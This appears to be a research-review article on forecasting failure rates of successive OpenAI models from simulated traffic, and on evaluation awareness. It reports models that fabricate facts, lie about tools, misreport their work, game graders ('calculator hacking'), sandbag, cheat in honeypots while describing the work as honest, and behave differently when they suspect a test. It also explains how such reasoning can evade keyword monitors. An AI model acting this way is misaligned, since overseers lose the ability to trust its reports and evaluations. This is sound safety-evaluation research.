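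After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered baselines. One was an error in the code for the challenging-prompt estimates. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. Each correction made simulation, OpenAI's own method, look worse.

Williams and colleagues give the results for all three versions. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if simulation had no real advantage. Researchers commonly take a result seriously when *p* is below 0.05.

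| Version | Categories in which simulation beat the previous rate | *p* | Categories in which it beat challenging prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, blind to outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they didn't clearly beat either baseline. The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging-prompt estimates, but those estimates contained the coding error. When the April forecasts are compared with the corrected estimates, *p* is just below 0.05. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't be called confirmatory, because they had seen the outcomes before correcting the error.

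Anyone can read the registration, and outsiders can recalculate most of the scores, but not the measured rates, from the published tables.

### Forecast and measured rates for GPT-5.4

The table gives the corrected figures, per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | Estimate from challenging prompts | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
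| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | – | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | – | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | – | 15.4 | 34.5 |
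| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | – | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | – | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | – | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | – | 3.1 | 5.2 |
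| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Stating that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | – | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The best result is for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and the simulation forecast was within 5% of the measured rate. Before release, the forecast would have been a useful warning of a large increase in a common failure.

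Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 2 of the measured rate. The other five, for fabricated facts, calculator hacking, claims of real-world experiences, emotional reliance and extremism, were too low. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is worse than expected.

Across all three releases, the 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some categories are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast will put them in roughly the right order and get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, for example, the correlation calculated from the table is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rates.

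OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5× across the three releases. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of this size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median error was about 1.5× with either method, so simulation would have to forecast changes better to justify the extra work.

### Will a failure become more or less common?

Evaluators can use either simulation or challenging prompts to forecast whether a failure will become more or less common. With simulation, they compare the old and new models' failure rates on the same prefixes. Williams and colleagues published these comparisons for nine categories at three releases, 27 cases in all. Simulation got the direction right in 20 cases and challenging prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the measured rate changed by at least 1.5×, simulation was right in 12 and challenging prompts in 7.

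| Release | All changes: simulation | All changes: challenging prompts | Changes of at least 1.5×: simulation | Changes of at least 1.5×: challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Most of simulation's advantage across all 27 cases comes from GPT-5.1, for which OpenAI already had the outcomes when it ran the analysis. For GPT-5.4, the two methods did equally well overall, and simulation's better result on large changes is based on four cases.

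Extremism accounts for three of the 13 large changes. No model failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so this baseline showed no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong each time. Simulation was right all three times, but on little evidence. The simulated rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4, which probably means one flagged answer for the old model and two for the new one. Excluding extremism, simulation was right on 9 of the 10 large changes and challenging prompts were right on 7.

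Before release, a developer can't know which changes will be large and must decide whether to believe the forecast. According to the published figures, the simulated rate changed by at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those 12, and the measured change was also at least 1.5× in seven.

Both wrong forecasts in this group were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but after release it rose by about a quarter. The simulation also predicted a large fall in graphic violence, but the actual level barely changed.

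Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes, including those in categories that have no challenging prompts, such as lying about tools. The previous-rate baseline always forecasts no change, so it can't predict a direction.

### How one common failure can decide the result

Williams and colleagues used a likelihood score for their formal tests. They first calculated the probability of the measured number of failures if the forecast rate were correct. For example, if a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is correct, a sample of 700,000 turns should contain about 70 failures, so 75 would be unsurprising and 200 would be almost impossible. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the number of turns, so a lower score means a better forecast.

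For rare failures, the extra penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately

penalty = *r* × (*x* − 1 − ln *x*),

where *r* is the measured rate and *x* is the forecast divided by *r*. A perfect forecast has *x* = 1 and no penalty. Because the formula multiplies by *r*, missing by a given factor costs much more in a common category than in a rare one.

Fabricated facts had the highest measured rate, 322.3 per 100,000 turns. The simulation's forecast was 127.2, so *x* is 0.39 and the penalty is about 105 points with *r* per 100,000 turns. The previous-rate forecast was 267.7, and its penalty is about 5 points. For extremism, the simulation was off by a larger factor, 3.5 instead of 2.5, but the penalty is only about 2.5 points.

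| Category | Simulation's penalty minus the previous rate's, in points |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | +57.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | +13.8 |
| Needless confirmation | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | −97.4 |
| The other 15 categories together | +1.9 |
| All 20 categories | +64.6 |

Simulation therefore finished slightly behind the previous-rate baseline overall, although it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. It would have finished 35 points ahead if the fabricated facts category were excluded, or 162 points behind if the category for lying about tools were excluded instead.

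The copying error also shows how sensitive the total is to a single number. With GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts wrongly entered as 74, simulation was about 156 points ahead. Correcting that rate moved the total by 221 points, which accounts for the entire difference between the April and final results.

To calculate *p*, the researchers assumed that neither method was really better, so each category's difference was equally likely to favour either one. They reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and calculated the share of combinations at least as favourable to simulation as the real result. For the previous-rate baseline, that share was 66%. For the nine categories with challenging prompts, it was 24 of 512 combinations, which gives the *p* of 0.047.

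Much of simulation's lead over challenging prompts came from two categories, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 had not failed on any of the challenging prompts in either category, so both baseline forecasts depended on the half failure that the researchers added. Without these two categories, the lead would fall from 55 points to 22, and *p* would rise to 0.19. Arguably, they still belong in the comparison, because a test that a model passes completely gives little idea of how often it will fail in use.

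Williams and colleagues attribute the simulation's poor result against the previous-rate baseline to two things. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of no change was close, and the simulation's fixed bias caused the most error in those same categories. Where rates changed by at least 1.5×, simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of 11 categories. Where they changed less, it was closer in only 3 of 9. However, dividing the categories this way makes the contrast almost inevitable, because the previous rate is by definition off by at least 1.5× in every category of the first group and by less in every category of the second.

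Using only the relative change from the simulation, as OpenAI later did for GPT-5.6 Sol, can reduce this bias. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's measured rate of 17.8 by the same proportion gives a forecast of about 31, closer to GPT-5.4's measured rate of 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1. Over the nine categories with published figures, this method would have reduced the median error from about 1.5× to 1.25×. But the calculation is made in hindsight, and it improves the forecast in only four of the nine categories.

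### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live service, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release:

measured ÷ forecast = (measured ÷ rate(5.4→5.4)) × (rate(5.4→5.4) ÷ rate(5.4→5.2)).

The first bracket is the environment part, where the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the simulation differs from live use. The second bracket is the prefix part, where the model and the simulation stay the same but the conversations change.

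For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×.

Calculator hacking is the clearest case, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 turns and a measured rate of 35.2. The change in conversations can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, so GPT-5.4 can't have done this more than about four times per 100,000 turns when replaying its own conversations. Something in the simulation must have suppressed the behaviour. The researchers suspect a software mismatch, and poor imitation of the browser tool may also have contributed.

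The forecast was far below GPT-5.2's measured rate of 11.0, which suggested that the problem would almost disappear, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. OpenAI adds that even occasional large errors make other forecasts harder to trust, because a large predicted increase could be real or come from the simulation.

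OpenAI considers it good news that the environment was the main cause, since software is generally easier to fix than changes in user behavior. The published figures for the earlier releases are less reassuring. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Case | Forecast from the previous model's conversations | Replay of the model's own conversations | Measured in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, hate | 20.2 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
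| GPT-5.1, harassment | 38.6 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2, violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.2, self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

For hate, violent wrongdoing and self-harm, replaying the model's own conversations gave rates close to the measured ones, so the simulation worked well. The forecast was too low because the earlier conversations used as prefixes contained fewer occasions for the model to fail. For violent wrongdoing, the error due to the prefixes was 4.2×, well above the maximum of about 2.5× for GPT-5.4. If OpenAI changed the simulation between these runs, that could explain some of the difference.

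For harassment, the two parts of the error partly cancelled. The simulation lowered GPT-5.1's rate by a factor of 2.1, but the GPT-5 conversations led to slightly more harassment than GPT-5.1's own, so the forecast was off by only 1.8×. Because the errors can cancel, fixing only the simulation could make some forecasts worse.

Williams and colleagues think using more recent conversations would reduce the prefix part, because misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week while the same model is deployed.

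### Real prompts on both sides

OpenAI did not compare real traffic with synthetic cases in this study, because its challenging prompts are real prompts too.

The comparison is a fairly clean test of how selecting prompts affects the forecast. Both sets contain the words of real users, so simulation's advantage can't come from more natural writing. Simulation forecast large changes better, which supports the argument that developers should sample at random when they want to know how often a model will fail. But the two methods also calculate the rate differently, since simulation counts failures directly and the challenging-prompt estimate depends on a line through three points. A developer with scores from ten earlier models might get better forecasts from the same prompts.

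The study gives no direct evidence about hand-written or model-generated cases. Williams and colleagues treat challenging prompts as a strong baseline because one might expect real prompts to predict live behaviour at least as well as invented ones. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and invented cases that closely match the mix of subjects in ordinary traffic could forecast better than real prompts chosen for their difficulty.

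OpenAI could convert its scores on synthetic tests into rates in the same way and compare those forecasts with the measured rates. This would be especially useful for the 9 categories of deception and other misaligned actions, where the study had no test-based baseline. For those categories, and for mental health and emotional reliance, the study compared the simulation's forecasts only with the assumption that rates would not change.

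### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, it called the method experimental and warned of significant biases, which it could see when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. It expected GPT-5.5 to show some kinds of misaligned behaviour more often than GPT-5.4 and others less often.

These forecasts can't be tested fairly because OpenAI later changed the simulation. The harassment figures suggest how much such changes can matter. OpenAI forecast a rate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But when it simulated both models with the new method, it found no statistically significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the drop in the forecasts therefore probably comes from the change in measurement or traffic rather than from better behaviour.

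Based on its simulated comparison, OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, but with significant changes in four categories. It expected sexual content to rise and misrepresented work to fall, as mentioned earlier. It also expected harmful replies on mental health to fall by roughly 40% and concealed uncertainty by 10%.

OpenAI counted a change as significant if *p* was below 0.1, with no correction for testing many categories. If none of 20 categories had really changed, about two would still pass this test by chance, so some of the four significant changes may not be real.

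The simulation showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, a developer would want to know whether the simulation can now reproduce this behaviour before relying much on that result.

The GPT-5.6 card does report a check of the simulation itself. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for forbidden content, and most of the differences could be due to chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median error was 1.5×, and several differences were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had corrected the software mismatch it blamed for the earlier errors, but the simulation still distorted some rates. These figures exclude the prefix part, so they don't show how accurate a forecast made before release would be.

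In the safety overview of its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a simulated comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks. The overview doesn't include measured ChatGPT rates to compare with the July forecasts. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists later cards and updates, including an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Testing the July forecasts properly would require OpenAI to publish GPT-5.6 Sol's rates in live use, measured with the same graders.

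## Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A forecast from replayed conversations assumes that the model would give the same answers in live use, which may be false if the model can recognise a test. For example, a model might break a rule in 1% of turns when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected a test in 99% of written test cases and 5% of real turns, it would break the rule in 0.01% of test cases and 0.95% of real turns. A larger test set would estimate the 0.01% rate more precisely, but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0.95%.

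### Three measures for GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. The most direct was a detector, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the full record of a conversation or task and decided whether it came from real use or from an evaluation. This shows what the model can work out when asked, but the tested copy may never have considered the question.

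The researchers also looked for signs that the tested copy had considered whether it was being tested. One monitor searched its chain of thought for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight. A model that reasons about whether hidden checks will run on its code is metagaming, even if it never mentions a test.

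Williams and colleagues applied these measures to real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, to replays in which GPT-5.2 answered in its own past conversations, and to traditional tests. The traditional tests included competition mathematics, programming tasks, impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

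| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 2.1–14% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | 0.007–0.047% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% | 0.05–0.31% |

The last column gives the widest ranges consistent with the paper's statement that all three replay rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real-traffic rates. Even at the top of these ranges, replays look far more like real use than traditional tests do. In the example above, a model that suspected a test in 14% of replayed turns would fail 0.86% of the time in the replay, only about a tenth below its real rate.

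That calculation assumes that suspicion is equally likely in every conversation. If the model becomes suspicious mainly when it has a tempting opportunity to misbehave, a small rise in suspicion could hide a large share of the failures.

The detector's chain of thought suggests it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments. A replay keeps those users' messages, so the detector will probably flag many of the same conversations again.

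As with other graders, if the monitor raises false alarms on both replays and real traffic, the two can seem more alike than they are. But false alarms can hardly explain why both differ so much from the alignment tests, where the monitor flagged metagaming in 62% to 76% of samples.

The comparison shows that exam questions, coding exercises and elaborate tests of honesty are easy to recognise. The traditional tests included no invented ordinary chats and no sets of challenging prompts taken from traffic. A well-written synthetic conversation about a rental contract might be much harder to spot.

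The replay was also an easier case than a forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue from another model's replies, which it might notice it didn't write. One of the 20 tracked categories counts answers in which the model states that it is in an evaluation, and results for this category were published for GPT-5.4 answering in GPT-5.2's conversations. The forecast of 2.7 per 100,000 turns was close to the measured 2.2, but the forecast rests on only about five flagged answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.8 per 100,000. These figures also leave out any recognition that the model doesn't state.

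### How metagaming develops in training

The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where a player is metagaming if they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their character does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, uses the broader idea of metagaming because it is often unclear whether a model believes it is in a test. In one scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, the model used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably.

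Metagaming can also occur without any belief about tests. A model might follow an instruction only because it expects a monitor to catch a violation. It would then have less reason to behave well in a setting where it expected nobody to keep logs, even if it knew the setting was real.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how this reasoning developed in o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. This stage was meant to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but broader metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

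In the log scenario, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This suggests that the increase did not happen just because the model wrote more and so had more chances to mention graders.

Incentives had a clearer effect. In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. It did not increase when they still told the model that it was being evaluated but said that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

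In the scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely, the share of misaligned actions either rose or stayed about as high as before, even though metagaming might be expected to improve behaviour in tests by leading a model to try to please its graders. The later stages of training then had very different effects in different scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming, end of capability training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, end of capability training | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
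|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

In the log scenario, the model almost stopped falsifying the log and almost stopped mentioning graders in its chain of thought. This looks like a success, but the model might still have been taking graders into account without writing about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell whether it was. Punishing the model in training whenever its chain of thought mentions graders could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to hide that reasoning instead of stopping it.

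Even when a model writes about graders, a monitor may miss it. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario. The researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. A monitor that searched only for words like "test" and "evaluation" would have missed such passages.

*where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, mentions a case in which Anthropic's model Mythos behaved as if it recognised a test but showed no sign of this in its chain of thought. Low rates of stated awareness are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. The detector is more useful here because it can find cues that the tested model never mentioned.

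Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Reviewers manually confirmed it in about 0.03% of turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic. Different models produced the two samples, so the rates don't show that coding agents metagame less. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed that it knew it was in deployment.

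When developers catch a model misbehaving in use, they often turn the incident into a test and train later models until they pass it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this can unintentionally favour models that behave well when they expect someone to check. A model could learn to recognise the kinds of incident its developer has caught before, and still misbehave in others.

### Does recognition make behaviour better or worse?

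People usually worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards, but in November 2026 OpenAI published a result in the opposite direction.

The Argentine news site Infobae gives the figures from this study, which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respect warnings" with how the same models behaved in similar situations from de-identified Codex records. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

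The models also wrote in their chains of thought that they were in an evaluation much more often in the test than in real use. Depending on the model, they did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Even the lowest real-use rate is about 250 times the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. But the studies used different models, and the November study looked only at coding tasks that contained a warning, and such tasks may resemble tests even when they are real.

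Mistaking real use for a test could itself cause harm. For example, an agent that thinks a customer's database is fake might be less careful about deleting it.

### Guessing the wrong purpose

Hsu and Arnesen suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

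Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a file. A well-trained agent should ignore these instructions. But suppose an agent is cleaning up a code repository and finds a note in one folder: "Do not delete these files. The billing system still needs them." If the agent thinks the note was planted to test whether it resists prompt injection, it may ignore the note and delete the files, and so fail a test of whether it heeds legitimate warnings.

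This would explain how recognizing a test can lower a score. In real use, the agent is less likely to reason about what an examiner wants and more likely to treat the note as information about the billing system.

However, sorting attempts by the model's guess doesn't prove that the guess caused the result. Some notes may be clearer than others, and a clear note would make the purpose easier to guess and the warning easier to obey. To separate these explanations, researchers need to keep the task the same and change only what the model believes about the task's purpose. In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says its experiments suggest that the model's belief about what is being tested "can help explain this gap".

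Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap between the test and real use, which was 37.4 points at its largest. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the correct guess, the overall success rate would have risen by about 15 points, from 46.1% to 61.3%.

Differences between the tasks could account for some of the rest, because Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real cases only approximately. Suppose a model respects 50% of the warnings that get in the way of finishing its task and 95% of those that don't. If every warning in the test gets in the way but only 30% of those in real use do, the model would respect 50% of warnings in the test and 81.5% in real use. This 31.5-point gap would arise without any evaluation awareness.

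The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, so a developer could use it to choose between two models, but not to forecast how often either would ignore a warning. Even the comparison needs some caution, because six models from one company are a small sample, and newer models may do better in both settings because they are more capable.

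### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Some evidence from another company's model fits the usual worry better. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line at the start that read "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

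Only one line changed, so the comparison avoids the matching problem in OpenAI's study. But that line both mentions the test and hints at what it measures. The result could mean that Fable 5.2 behaves better in any test, or only when the prompt includes a hint that its behaviour is being measured.

Another of peralice's results points towards the second explanation. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a benchmark of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on a programming task from TerminalBench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark of technical skill whose scoring had exploitable flaws. If Fable 5.2 avoided cheating whenever it recognised a test, it would probably have avoided cheating on this task too, though a single task is not enough to settle the matter.

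The low honeypot rates also nearly misled the tester, peralice, who skimmed the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference was material.

peralice calls the research very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the drop from 34% to 7% comes from one environment. The added line was also the one that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, so other hints might have less effect. And since a real test wouldn't normally announce itself, the experiment shows what the model does when it is told about a test, but not how often it would notice one unaided.

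Anthropic has published figures on the second question. They concern Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with more permissive safeguards, according to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card:

| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness |
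|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

For each transcript, an investigating model used interpretability tools, which read some of what is happening inside the tested model, and a judge then gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. This method can detect awareness that the model never writes down, so the figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's counts of explicit statements. The figures also come from automated audits rather than ordinary use.

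A score of 6 doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been. The model may have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or gone along with one because it thought nothing was real. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, a reader who learns that awareness rose from 36% to 43% can't tell how far to adjust the other safety results.

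Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, says models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might do this on a test of dangerous capabilities to improve its chances of being deployed. If it recognised the test and sandbagged, it would look less capable than it is, but its honesty scores would not change.

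Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score, so developers can't correct test scores by a fixed factor. The OpenAI models did worse in one test that they recognised, and Fable 5.2 did better in one that was openly labelled as a test. A correction measured on one model and one test may shift scores in the wrong direction for another model or test.

### Making synthetic cases look real

If a test case doesn't look like a test, the developer has less need to know what the model would do if it recognised one. Developers can try rewriting existing cases to remove signs that they are tests, but *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt that had little success. The reasons Claude gave for why the prompts looked artificial included file paths that seemed planted to test for leaks (43%), an artificial ethical dilemma (37%) and a scenario that contained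 everything needed for a perfect test case (31%).

These are features of the scenario, so better wording won't remove them. A test of whether an agent will leak a secret needs a secret, a way to leak it and a reason to do so. In a short prompt, all three appear within a few paragraphs, while in real work they might be scattered over months of email, among thousands of unrelated messages.

Model-written cases can also reveal that they are tests. Anthropic's Petri, a tool in which one model audits another, has to invent the standing instructions, tools and code for each scenario. Anthropic says these often contain signs that a capable model can use to recognize the test.

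*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses real work to find out where such signs come from. The institute collected records of tasks its staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then summarised the tasks and ran them again in its testing environment. It also ran scenarios there that gave the agent a chance to sabotage research.

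This lets testers separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. For example, a detector might flag 5% of the original records, 30% of the same tasks in the testing environment and 80% of the sabotage scenarios. The environment, together with any detail lost in the summaries, would then account for 25 percentage points, and the sabotage scenarios for another 50. More realistic file systems and tool results could reduce the 25 points but not the 50.

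The institute thinks the task itself may unavoidably raise some suspicion. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model with this information has good reason to suspect a test, even if every detail of the scenario is realistic. If developers start to use models for that work, the same scenario will become more believable.

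Ivanov and Africa (2026) report more success with LURE, a method for producing realistic tests, which they applied to scheming, sabotage of AI safety work and sycophancy. They found LURE's tests much harder to tell from real use than widely used benchmarks or the output of other synthetic generators. Some were nearly as realistic as real conversations with users. This is evidence that synthetic cases don't have to be recognisable as tests.

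Even a realistic case isn't representative, however, so its failure rate can't serve as a forecast by itself.

Ivanov and Africa measured realism by looking for places where the tested model said it was in a test, and by asking a judge model how likely each record was to be an evaluation. They checked this procedure on a large set of real and test records, and recommend publishing realism scores alongside test results. Anthropic has pointed out that the first kind of measure misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so, and that the second depends on how well judge models can estimate this likelihood.

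Anthropic has also started basing some of its test scenarios on real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard. The tester still adds the temptation, which may stand out, but the files and requests around it come from real work and won't look invented. Anthropic doesn't rely on realism alone and says it will maintain other arguments for safety.

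In replayed agent tasks, inconsistent results from the tool simulator can reveal to the model that it is in a simulation, even when the task is real. The low detection rates for GPT-5.2's ChatGPT conversations may not hold for a long coding task with hundreds of simulated calls, or for newer models. OpenAI says that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so a developer would have to repeat the detector test for every release, with the new model as the detector.

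## Why a set of conversations ages and how to refresh it

Testing a new model also requires new conversations, because users wrote their messages in the old ones in response to a different model. The choir treasurer, for example, was responding to that model when she asked about the forty records.

The effect can build up over a conversation. In an invented example, a user writing a romance asks in the fifth message for a sexually explicit scene. One model declines, and the user moves on to the next chapter. Another model writes the scene, and the user asks for five more like it. The second model's traffic contains six turns in which a model might break the rules on sexual content, compared with one in the first model's traffic. A tester who replays only the first model's conversations will miss the other five.

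Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the model's replies. If a service adds a tool for editing spreadsheets, people start asking it for help with their budgets. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts as reasons past traffic may not match how people use a more capable model. Its tests covered successive releases in one series, and Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities jumped suddenly.

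### One model in two sets of conversations

GPT-5.2 produced forbidden sexual content in 37.8 of every 100,000 answers when it was replayed in GPT-5.1's conversations, and in 100.3 when it was replayed in its own. The rate in live use was 88.7. The simulation came within about 13% of the live rate when it used GPT-5.2's own conversations, but the forecast from GPT-5.1's conversations was too low by a factor of 2.3.

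These figures come from an appendix table in the paper by Williams and colleagues. Each row has two simulated rates, with no label showing which model's conversations were used for each. In the GPT-5.4 rows, the second rate matches the 5.4→5.2 forecast published elsewhere in the paper. The first rate evidently comes from the older model replaying its own conversations. This is almost certainly true for GPT-5, because the study has no earlier traffic. The same order is assumed here for every row.

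The table also gives several rates for hateful content per 100,000 answers. A dash means that no number was published for that combination.

| Who answers | In GPT-5's conversations | In GPT-5.1's conversations | In GPT-5.2's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 37.9 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 27.6 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 25.1 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each have two entries, and both models failed about 1.9 times as often in GPT-5.1's conversations as in the other set. In live use, GPT-5.1 produced hateful content more than three times as often as GPT-5 and about twice as often as GPT-5.2. Its replies may have encouraged users to continue the same way, or left hateful text in the prefix for the next model to build on.

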